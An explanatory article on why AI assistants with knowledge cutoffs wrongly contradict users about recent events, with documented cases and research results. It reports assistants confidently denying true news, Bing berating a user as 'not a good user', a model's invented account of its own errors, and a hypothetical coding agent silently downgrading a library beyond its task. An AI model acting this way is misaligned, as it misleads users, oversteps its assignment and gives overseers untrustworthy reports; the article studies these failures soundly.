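# Knowledge cutoffs and AI assistants that wrongly correct users about recent facts

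## What a knowledge cutoff is and what counts as a wrong correction

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on large amounts of it. The developer stops collecting that text at some point, so the training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. People use the assistant for months or years past that date, while governments change and companies release new products. When a user mentions one of these changes while asking for help with something else, the assistant sometimes replies that the user is mistaken, for example that no such product exists or that the former minister is still in office. If the user was right, that reply is a wrong correction.

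### How a model comes to be out of date

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the collected text. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. After enough repetition, the weights hold a great deal of factual information, because facts such as who holds which office help predict the next word of a news article. Papers call what the model can produce from its weights alone parametric knowledge, and a plainer name is trained knowledge. This knowledge isn't stored as it would be in a database, and no fact in it is labeled with the date it was last true.

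A further phase, post-training, teaches the model to behave as an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations and on people's judgements of which answer is better (preference data), some of which can be newer than the main body of text. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing models' predictions of real events, a published cutoff may refer only to the first phase, and preference data collected later can give the model a little information from after that date.

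After training, the developer freezes the weights, and nothing a user types will change them. If a user tells the assistant on Monday that a minister has resigned, it may still say in a new conversation on Tuesday that the minister is in office, unless the product saved a note and added it to the new conversation. Retraining would update the weights, but it takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power and electricity. Stuff's consumer guide *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* explains that companies therefore retrain in batches and release each result as a new version.

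The knowledge gap is the time between a model's cutoff and the day someone uses it. It grows every day a model stays in use, and a new release shortens it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ends in January 2026, it came out on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic will not retire it before 9 June 2027. It was therefore more than four months behind at release and will be more than sixteen months behind on the earliest day it can be retired. Its successor had a shorter gap at release, with a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. But the same page still listed a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025, a year and a half before that release. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Haiku 5.5 instead, and all four models in the lineup have June 2026 cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*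 gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model.

These are stated cutoffs, the dates that developers publish. They can differ from the effective cutoff, the date to which a model's knowledge of a given subject reaches. A developer can also publish two cutoffs for the same model. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the date through which Haiku 4.5's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data.

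### What the model has in front of it

When a user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one long text, called the context, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer, or an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model), places before the conversation. It then includes the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies and any documents the user has attached. It also includes tool results, the text returned when the model calls a search engine, a program or some other service.

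A model's trained knowledge contains no information from after the cutoff, except for a little that leaks in through later training data. Any part of the context can supply newer information, though some parts are much better suited to this than others. An operator can rewrite a system prompt on any day and could add the name of a new president, but nobody can list everything that has happened since training ended. The system prompt may at least contain today's date, which helps in a limited way. If the cutoff is in January and the system prompt is dated October, a model can infer that about eight months are missing from its knowledge, but not what happened in them.

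A user's message may contain this morning's news, a rumour or a misremembered fact, and all three reach the model as the same kind of text. Documents are unreliable in the same way, since an attached article may be a day old, ten years old or forged.

The usual remedy is to give the model tool results. OpenAI recommends web search and file search to developers who want a model to cover events after its training. However, search is not always available. Anthropic's documentation notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search. The model also has to use the tool, which is why Stuff calls search a patch. An assistant may answer from its weights even when it can search, as some users found when they asked about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

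In the typical wrong correction, then, something in the context is newer than the weights, and the answer follows the weights anyway.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a user says a new version of a program is out. The statement is either true or false, and the assistant can go along with it or deny it.

| | The assistant accepts the statement | The assistant denies the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The user is right** | Correct acceptance: the version is out, and the assistant helps the user install it | Wrong correction: the version is out, and the assistant answers that it does not exist |
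| **The user is wrong** | Wrong acceptance: nobody has released the version, and the assistant describes its features | Correct denial: nobody has released the version, and the assistant points this out |

The state of the world on the day of the conversation determines the row, because a statement that was false on the last day of training may have become true the week after. Tone does not affect the column, so a polite reply such as "I think you may be mixing this up with the previous version" still counts as a denial.

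An assistant can also avoid a wrong correction by saying that it doesn't know. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of how models respond to political questions that contain a claim, treats explicitly stating a lack of knowledge as the ideal response to uncertainty. For example, an assistant can say "I have no information about that version, which may be newer than my training" without contradicting the user. If it instead concludes that the version has not come out, it is making a denial that its lack of information doesn't support.

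An assistant that never denied anything would make no wrong corrections, but it would also go along with every false statement. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that they should decline, includes a question about how many Model Z cars a company sold. According to the accompanying text, the planned Model Z never reached the market. Any sales figure would be wrong, and the only good answer is to reject the question's premise, which an assistant that never denied anything could not do.

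The opposite policy, never denying what a user says, fails on the other row. If nine in ten of the statements users make about recent events are true (an invented figure), an assistant that always denies them is wrong nine times in ten, while one that never denies them is wrong once in ten. The second assistant makes fewer errors, but they all affect the users who most need correcting. Neither policy uses the evidence about which row a statement belongs in.

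That evidence is often weak. Compare the Model Z with a car that was still being planned when training ended and went on sale three months later. The training data describes both as planned and neither as on sale. In RefusalBench, a sentence in the context establishes whether the car is available. When a user mentions the car in conversation, there may be no such sentence, and the lack of a reported release in the training data is equally consistent with the car being on sale or not.

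A test made up entirely of false statements cannot detect wrong corrections, because an assistant that denies everything gets full marks. The study of political questions collected responses to both true and false claims but analysed only those to false claims, which is listed as a limitation. Another acknowledged weakness is that the material, German parties' positions for the European election of June 2024, may be newer than the training data of the models tested. A model could therefore lack the facts because they came after its training data.

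### Two errors that look similar

A stale answer is an out-of-date reply to a user who has claimed nothing. For example, a user asks who the prime minister is, and the assistant names the previous one, with no sign in its context that anything has changed. In a wrong correction, the user has just supplied such a sign and the assistant rejects it. More recent training data would help with both failures, but the remedy for wrong corrections also depends on how much weight the assistant should give a user's claim.

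Invention differs from a wrong correction in that the assistant asserts something false rather than denying something true. When Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, the bot summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9 per cent. The developer Dmitri Brereton could not find that figure anywhere in the document, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). The same month, Kahn (2023) reported in *ChatGPT's inaccuracies are causing real harm* that ChatGPT had been recommending OpenCage, a German mapping company, for locating mobile phones by their number. OpenCage has never offered this service, but customers kept signing up for it and being disappointed. More scepticism would have helped in both cases, whereas an assistant that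 makes a wrong correction is too sceptical, or sceptical of the wrong thing.

### Bing Chat and the year 2022

The Bing chatbot also produced an early, widely reported case of a wrong correction. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list. One of them, who posted on Reddit as Curious_Evolver, asked it where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had been in cinemas since December 2022. The town was Blackpool, England, according to *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023).

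The bot answered that the film was not out yet and would open in December 2022. So far, the answer was only out of date. According to Business Today (2023), the user then asked for the date, and the bot correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that the film must therefore have been released, the bot denied it and told the user to wait about ten months, saying that 12 February 2023 "is before December 16, 2022".

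When the user objected that 2022 could not be in the future, the bot kept its conclusion but changed the year it gave. It now said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022 and claimed to know this from "the web, the news, the calendar, and the time", according to Fast Company Middle East. It invited the user to check the date on a device, and the user's phone showed 2023. The bot replied that the phone might be faulty and said it hoped the user could get it fixed soon, according to Vice's *Users Report Microsoft's 'Unhinged' Bing AI Is Lying, Berating Them*. In The Decoder's account, it also suggested that the phone might have a virus.

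Bing then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and added, "You have not been a good user", according to The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023). It ended with three options, which Pringle reproduces: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Curious_Evolver wrote on Reddit, "Not a nice experience tbh", followed by "Funny though too."

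The evidence consists of screenshots, and The Verge warned that nobody could confirm all the Bing conversations then in circulation. This exchange has better support than most because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, got the same behaviour when he asked about another film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*. The bot again said the year was 2022 and told him that he was "confused or delusional".

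The Decoder reported that users had got the bot to give 2021 as the end of its training. Text from 2021 could describe the *Avatar* sequel only as a film still to come, which explains the bot's first answer. But it doesn't explain why the answer didn't change after the bot had produced the correct date itself, when both that date and the user's correction were in the context.

Microsoft told Fortune, where Pringle's report appeared, that it expected mistakes during a preview. Its post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, focused on long conversations. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the model could become confused or slip into an unintended tone. It also acknowledged trouble with very timely data such as live sports scores, but did not mention the dispute over the year. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day.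 Such a limit can shorten an argument, but the bot had already said in its first reply that the film had not yet been released.

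## Where wrong corrections occur: news, officeholders, software and prices

Bing's chatbot was in preview when it disputed the year, but people have reported similar denials every year since. In July 2024, a writer for BGR asked ChatGPT about the American presidential race a day after Joe Biden had withdrawn, and ChatGPT replied that he was still running. It also told the writer that Donald Trump had not been shot, a week after a gunman fired at Trump at a campaign event in Pennsylvania. Such replies fall somewhere between a stale answer and a wrong correction. The writer only asked whether Biden had pulled out, but the question itself suggested that he might have.

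### News and deaths

Deaths produce the clearest cases, because the assistant's old knowledge (the person is alive) and the user's news cannot both be right.

A gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Soon after videos of the shooting began to spread on X, a user asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, whether Kirk could have survived. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok joked about Kirk taking a roast well and added, "Yes, he survives this one easily." When another user objected that a bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, Grok still claimed he had survived. NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) reports that the next day, the X account of Perplexity, a search engine that writes out its answers, stated that nobody had shot Kirk and that he was "still alive". The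 OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI failures, also records the denials, but it draws on press articles and so adds no independent check. The bots' own posts are better evidence, because anyone could read them on X.

In the first hours after a shooting, reliable reports are few and faked videos are common, so a careful person might hold back from confirming the news. This partly excuses an assistant that does the same, but not one that says the victim is fine.

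That excuse does not apply to Leo, the assistant in the Brave web browser, which lets users choose among models from several developers. In a thread on Brave's support forum, *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, a user reported that Leo, running a Claude Sonnet model, denied that Kirk had been assassinated. The reply on Brave's behalf called this a recurring problem with some of Leo's models. Brave had reproduced it in the official chat products for Claude and for Qwen, a Chinese model family. This suggests that Brave's own software was not at fault, and it makes the case one of the better-supported ones.

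Brave explained that the Sonnet version in Leo did not know of Kirk's death because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025, two months before the shooting. But Brave was "not sure why the models are so 100% adamant that it's a factual error". It planned a small change to the system prompt and expected the next Sonnet release to solve the problem for that model. A later cutoff would cover Kirk's death, but the new model would still not know about events after its own cutoff.

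*The problem with Perplexity (and other AI assistants)* (2026), by a blogger who signs as The Old Wolf, describes the most persistent denial. On Friday 20 March 2026, he read that the actor Chuck Norris had died and asked Perplexity whether the story was true. He writes that Perplexity called it a hoax. He then supplied reports from several news outlets and the family's statement on Norris's official Instagram account. Perplexity answered that there was no such announcement, that no reliable reports existed and that Norris was alive. It confirmed the death only the following morning. The blogger published thirteen links into the conversation, so readers can check his summary against it for as long as Perplexity keeps the thread online.

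He also asked what had gone wrong. Perplexity's reply suggested that the system can briefly mistake a wave of true reports for a rumour because of earlier hoaxes, or fail to find a particular post. Both are plausible, since false reports of celebrity deaths are common. But the explanation is very weak evidence of the cause, because the model produced it in the same way as the denials, and nothing in the exchange indicates that it had access to a record of its own searches. It also placed the denials "earlier in the day", when the user had just said that they came the previous morning.

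If the blogger's account is accurate, the Norris case shows that web access does not prevent a wrong correction, even when the user has already done the search.

### Officeholders

Changes of office are easier to test systematically, because "who holds this post?" has one right answer on any given day. The examples come mostly from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were real ones from audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising.

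They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), and 20% of responses had a significant problem with accuracy, ranging from 18 to 22% across the four assistants. Much of the 45%, the figure that later coverage repeats, consists of responses with missing or irrelevant links, which have nothing to do with old knowledge.

The broadcasters named outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. When asked "Who is the Pope?" at the end of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one test, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot called Francis the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. An assistant told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor, a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and that Jens Stoltenberg still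 led NATO. Gemini gave a Belgian broadcaster the name of a former justice minister instead of the current one. In an answer for Radio France, Gemini treated Trump's second term as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

These stale answers show that all these products had outdated information that could lead to a wrong correction, but not whether they would have corrected the journalist for writing, "Now that Leo is pope...".

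One question did contain a true claim: "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams went to the International Space Station for a planned eight days but stayed just over nine months because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that no astronauts had been stuck and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, "This is a misconception", and listed possible reasons for the user's "confusion", including misinformation. Both replies fully qualify as wrong corrections. Each broadcaster asked Gemini the question once, so at least two of about 22 answers denied the premise. The number could be higher, because the EBU and BBC describe examples and do not count denials. Old knowledge may be only part of the cause. The astronauts' trouble began in June 2024, a year before the test,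 and the reply to RTP focused on whether anyone was *currently* stranded, which was not the question.

In the same study, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. When an assistant lacks a fact but answers anyway, it has to go along with the user or contradict them, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

The EBU (2025) said at publication that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

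The closest thing to a follow-up is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which presents the first results of a new series by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days, which was correct because the women's team won the European Championship that year, and 2022 on others. The test again measures stale answers, but repeating the questions is useful because it shows that a product can have access to the newer fact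 and still miss it a day later.

### What the error rates count

Two academic studies come closer to measuring how assistants handle events after their cutoffs, though neither counts denials.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems with web search on over fourteen days in February 2026. Each day they gave every system the same multiple-choice questions, generated from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions. Every model's cutoff preceded the test, GPT-5's by more than sixteen months. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With search off, the systems' accuracy on the North American questions fell to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

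These scores are some indirect evidence that the systems rarely denied real events. Every question presupposed a real event and gave the day's date. A system that refused to believe in the event would have had to guess among five options and would usually have been wrong, so an error rate of 4 or 5% leaves room for few such refusals. But denial was hard to express because none of the options was "this did not happen", and a model could doubt the event and still pick the answer that its search results supported. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

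Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types, none of them specific to denials that an event happened. In 38.8% of the errors, the system had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a different source with different details. "Inference override", where the model relied on its own reasoning or prior beliefs over what it had retrieved, made up 8.2%, and confusion about time 1.8%. A denial could fall under either of these, or under failed retrieval, since a model that finds no report of an event may conclude that it did not happen. The share of denials is therefore unknown.

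The second-largest type includes a Hindi question about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers. The BBC article gave 7%, but the systems answered from English-language sources, which gave 10 to 12%. Nobody in the test had quoted the 7% figure to them. A user who had read the article and did quote it might well have received a confident correction with a citation.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions with false premises, each made by altering one detail of a real event. Accuracy among four leading systems fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The systems explicitly flagged between 36% (GPT-5) and 80% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the false premises. But the test did not measure how often they flag a *true* premise as false, so Gemini 3 Pro may simply flag more premises of both kinds.

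Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, do include true claims. Their collection of about 6,000 claims draws largely on fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the model must label each claim true or false, or answer "Unknown". To see the effect of the knowledge cutoff, they compared claims from before 2024 with claims that they describe as "after 2025", presumably 2025 itself, where the collection ends. These are the results without web search:

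| Model | F1, older claims | F1, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% | 64.4% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 48.7% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8% | 54.2% | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6% | 51.6% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 45.4% | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 48.5% | 10.8% | 29.3% |
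| Qwen-Plus | 64.8% | 51.9% | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The F1 score here averages how well a model identifies true claims and how well it identifies false ones. Every model scored lower on the newer claims. Every model also, appropriately, answered "Unknown" more often on them, but still gave a verdict on at least 70%. Some of those verdicts were little better than guesses. For GPT-4o, the correlation between verdict and truth (1 is perfect, 0 is guessing) fell from 0.405 on the older claims to −0.022 on the newer ones.

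That collapse may have happened because GPT-4o was guessing, which would produce both wrong acceptances and wrong corrections, or because it labelled nearly every new claim false, which would produce almost only wrong corrections. A model that labelled every claim false would get a correlation of zero and an F1 score of at most 50%, close to GPT-4o's results. A count of true claims labelled false would show which happened, but Yang and colleagues report only the combined scores. They also used the same two date ranges for every model instead of each model's own cutoff, and all seven models are now old.

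Web search corrected 53% of GPT-4o's errors and 60% of Moonshot-V1's. To save money, Yang and colleagues reran only the claims that the models had got wrong. They therefore could not count right answers that search would have made wrong, so the reported gain is a best case.

Other large surveys of chatbot accuracy have the same limitation. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a May 2026 study by the startup Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The published figure combines every kind of factual error, and the startup used its own AI model as the grader.

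### Software versions and model names

Software changes faster than governments do, and developers routinely mention AI models or versions of a package (a reusable bundle of code) that are only weeks old.

Liberman (2026), in *Conversational common ground*, describes a near miss. At the start of July 2026, it was widely reported that Anthropic had been permitted to release its model Fable 5 again, but Liberman's Claude app still opened each conversation with a notice that the model was unavailable. He asked the app, which was running Claude Sonnet 5, when that would change. Claude thought he meant the video game *Fable*, but gave a relevant answer when he made the question more specific. One commenter suggested that the notice was part of the app's interface and never entered the model's context. If so, the model had only an unfamiliar name to go on and matched it to the older game. Claude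 misread the question but did not wrongly correct him, since it did not say that Fable 5 didn't exist. Anthropic evidently saw denial as a risk too, since a later model's system prompt, quoted by Willison, instructs it not to deny that Fable 5 had been suspended in June.

Concern about coding tools is based more on how they work than on counted failures. Suppose a project's settings file asks for version 8 of a library, released last month, but the assistant's training data ends at version 7. In a chat window, the assistant may object that version 8 doesn't exist, briefly delaying and annoying a developer who has already installed it. The same mistake can do a little more harm when it comes from an automated reviewer, a program that comments on proposed code changes. If the team requires someone to resolve each comment, the change has to wait until a person answers the mistaken objection.

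An agent that edits files can act on the mistake without stating it. A developer asks it to fix an unrelated bug, and the agent also changes the 8 to a 7. Version 7 exists and installs normally, so there may be no error message, and the tests may pass, but the project loses any security fixes that came with version 8. The agent may then write new code to suit version 7, which makes the change harder to undo. An agent can also replace a newer model name with an older one. The older model usually still responds, at a different price and quality, and the developer may learn of the swap from the bill. An invented name would be safer, because the program would fail the first time anyone ran it.

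A silent edit is harder to catch than an objection in the chat window, which the user can read and dispute. The user has to spot the edit among the other changes, with no reason to suspect that line.

Yet this is also the easiest kind of dispute to settle. Most programming languages have a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which installation tools download files. A registry lists each package's published versions with their dates, and looking one up takes a single free request, usually well under a second. The result is also conclusive, which news reports seldom are. Perplexity had to judge whether reports of Norris's death were trustworthy, but for anyone installing a public package, a version exists if the registry has it. AI developers commonly offer a similar list of the model names their services accept.

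Companies keep private packages that no public registry lists, so a missing entry is weaker evidence than a present one. Attackers also publish malicious packages under plausible names, so a registry entry does not mean the package is safe. But neither problem justifies changing a version number from memory. An agent that cannot reach the registry can leave the line alone and mention its doubt.

### Prices

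There is little evidence on prices, and the closest documented case concerns a public payment. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers in Britain receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, according to TRT Haber, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude presented the outdated figure as current in some answers, more than a year after the change.

Published examples may understate how often assistants dispute prices, because few people would post a screenshot of an argument over £1.09. Wrong corrections about prices are also harder to prove than those that can be checked against a registry, because the same product can cost different amounts in two shops or countries on the same day. A user who reports a new subscription fee and an assistant that repeats the old one may both have been right somewhere. A wrong correction can still matter a good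 deal in a budget or an application for benefits.

### How often it happens

Published cases show that wrong corrections are not limited to one developer or one faulty release. Users have encountered them in products from Microsoft, Perplexity, Google and xAI, and Brave reproduced one in the official chats for both Claude and Qwen. They also occur in assistants with web access. However, a list of cases can't show how often wrong corrections happen, because it doesn't count the conversations without them.

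ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to a figure that Suzgun and colleagues cite. If one user in a million received a wrong correction each week, there would be 800 cases, more than enough for a steady flow of screenshots on social media. If one in a hundred did, there would be eight million cases, but people might see about as many screenshots, because users share the funny or outrageous ones and newspapers print a few of those.

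Selection also hides some wrong corrections. The Old Wolf could report Perplexity's error because he had other sources and trusted them. A user who accepts a wrong correction, and goes away believing that Norris is alive or that version 8 is a mistake, does not know there is an error to report, so these cases are the least likely to become public. Famous deaths are probably overrepresented for this reason, since the user soon finds out who was right.

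A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* reports that ChatGPT correctly confirmed Maduro's capture for one group of testers after denying it to another, and the models Full Fact tested changed their answers from one day to the next. A screenshot of one answer therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot gets that question wrong.

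A usable rate of wrong corrections would require a test in which users mention true and false claims about events after each model's cutoff while asking for help with something else. The test would count acceptances, denials and "I don't know" responses separately. Suzgun and colleagues have already built much of what it needs. They generate questions from each day's news, write false versions of some, and count how often a system objects to the false versions. They could also present the true versions in open conversation and count the objections to those.

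## Why a model misjudges how old its knowledge is

An assistant that could estimate how old its knowledge is would have a reason to hesitate before telling a user that a product doesn't exist or that a dead actor is alive. The estimate depends on today's date and the date the model's knowledge ends, and models are often wrong about both.

### Guessing today's date

A model has no clock and its weights are frozen, so it can only get the date from its context. If the context doesn't include it, the model produces the date its training makes most probable, usually one from the period its training text describes.

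In April 2025, a user was working on a script with Google's Gemini 2.5 when the model's visible reasoning described timestamps from 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to an incorrect clock on the user's machine. The user told it that the date was 3 April 2025. Gemini's reasoning listed a typing error by the user as the most likely explanation, and it answered that "according to my internal system clock and calendar data" it was 3 April 2024. The user posted the exchange on Google's developer forum as *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), and another user there pointed out that language models have no system clock. Gemini got only the year wrong, probably because it copied the day and month from the conversation and supplied the year from its training.

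People in the same thread reported that Gemini's consumer website gave the right date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. One of them said AI Studio gives the model no tools by default, so it can't look up the date. This explanation comes from a user, not Google, but it fits how models work.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines where a model's idea of the present comes from. One of its two measures uses verb tense. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future forms are more probable is the model's implicit present. Among 13 models that had not gone through post-training, it differed from the cutoff year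 by ten months on average. The implicit present was before the cutoff year in eight models, in the same year in four, and after it in one.

Researchers can also ask a model for the current year. Before post-training, the smaller of two open models called OLMo 2 gave years that averaged 2011 across ten such prompts, with a standard deviation of fifteen years. After the first stage of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every four-digit number in the post-training examples, the model answered 2223. The year an assistant states therefore depends heavily on the years in the sample conversations its developer used for post-training.

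A system prompt can correct the year a model states much more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. The researchers put each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 into the system prompt. A version of OLMo 2 that had seen such prompts in training stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among the other models, Qwen3.5-27B did best on verb tenses, matching the year 53.3% of the time, although it always stated the right year.

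An assistant may therefore give the correct date and still write as if it were earlier. Bing's chatbot did something similar in the dispute over *Avatar*, although nobody has run this test on that model. The 1.7% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because most of the 351 years are decades or centuries away from the training data. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, six years after the model's cutoff, the model did shift its verb tenses to match.

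### Stated and effective cutoffs

Even with the right date, a model can misjudge how old its knowledge is, because the published cutoff is an imperfect guide to where that knowledge ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and estimated it from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is lower on text that resembles the training data.

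Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The open model RedPajama was trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

The main reason is that developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A new release of the archive still contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023. The programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. An outdated version of an article could therefore appear several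 times, while the 2023 version usually appeared once.

Removing duplicates from training data can make a model's knowledge older. The builders of the Pile, an open collection of training text, deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the knowledge of models trained on it matched that month. When the developers of one of these models, Pythia, removed the duplicates and trained it again, its effective cutoff moved earlier because the extra copies no longer outweighed the old web pages.

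These are old models, and outsiders cannot check whether the leading developers have fixed the problem, because those developers don't publish their training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to some newer open models. Llama 3.1 8B, with a December 2023 cutoff, best matched Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019. The researchers count this as a 55-month error, and perplexity is a poor way to find the last date in the training data. But Cheng and colleagues used it to find which version of an article a model had learned best, and both findings can be true of the same model. Judging by its verb tenses, Llama 3.1 8B treats 2022 as the present, while its knowledge of frequently edited articles is closer to 2019.

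Even if the web held no old copies of pages, training data would cover the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an election leads to 100 web pages in its first month and 20 in each month after that (invented figures). The training data could include 560 pages about an election held two years before the cutoff, but only 100 about one held in the final month. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) suspected that recent years were underrepresented in this way in Llama 2's training data, but they did not examine the data. If they are right, a model can wrongly correct a user about something that happened before its stated cutoff. For example, its training data may include many pages announcing a product but hardly any reporting that it had gone on sale.

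Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for the effective cutoff by asking models about the news. They chose 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have known in advance. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then searched for the dates at which a model's average score dropped. These are six of the 35 models:

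| Model | Cutoff published by the developer | Cutoff reported by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
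| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had published cutoffs for 23 of the models. For 17 of them, even the last measured drop in accuracy came one to seventeen months before the published cutoff. Some models also lost accuracy in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones.

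Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop like Claude's may mark the end of a first phase of training. However, twelve of the 35 models, made by nine companies, had their first drop in that same month, February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training phase at once. The models could instead share a source of web text, or the questions about later events could happen to be harder. The final drops vary much more between models and are better evidence of where each one's knowledge ends.

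The scoring model might also give a high mark to a false answer because it sounds reasonable, a weakness that bears directly on wrong corrections. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is alive as of 2025, although he died in March of that year. They found that such scoring errors were too rare to hide the drops.

Models behaved very differently after their last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the later questions, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%, although all had instructions not to speculate.

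### What models report about their own cutoffs

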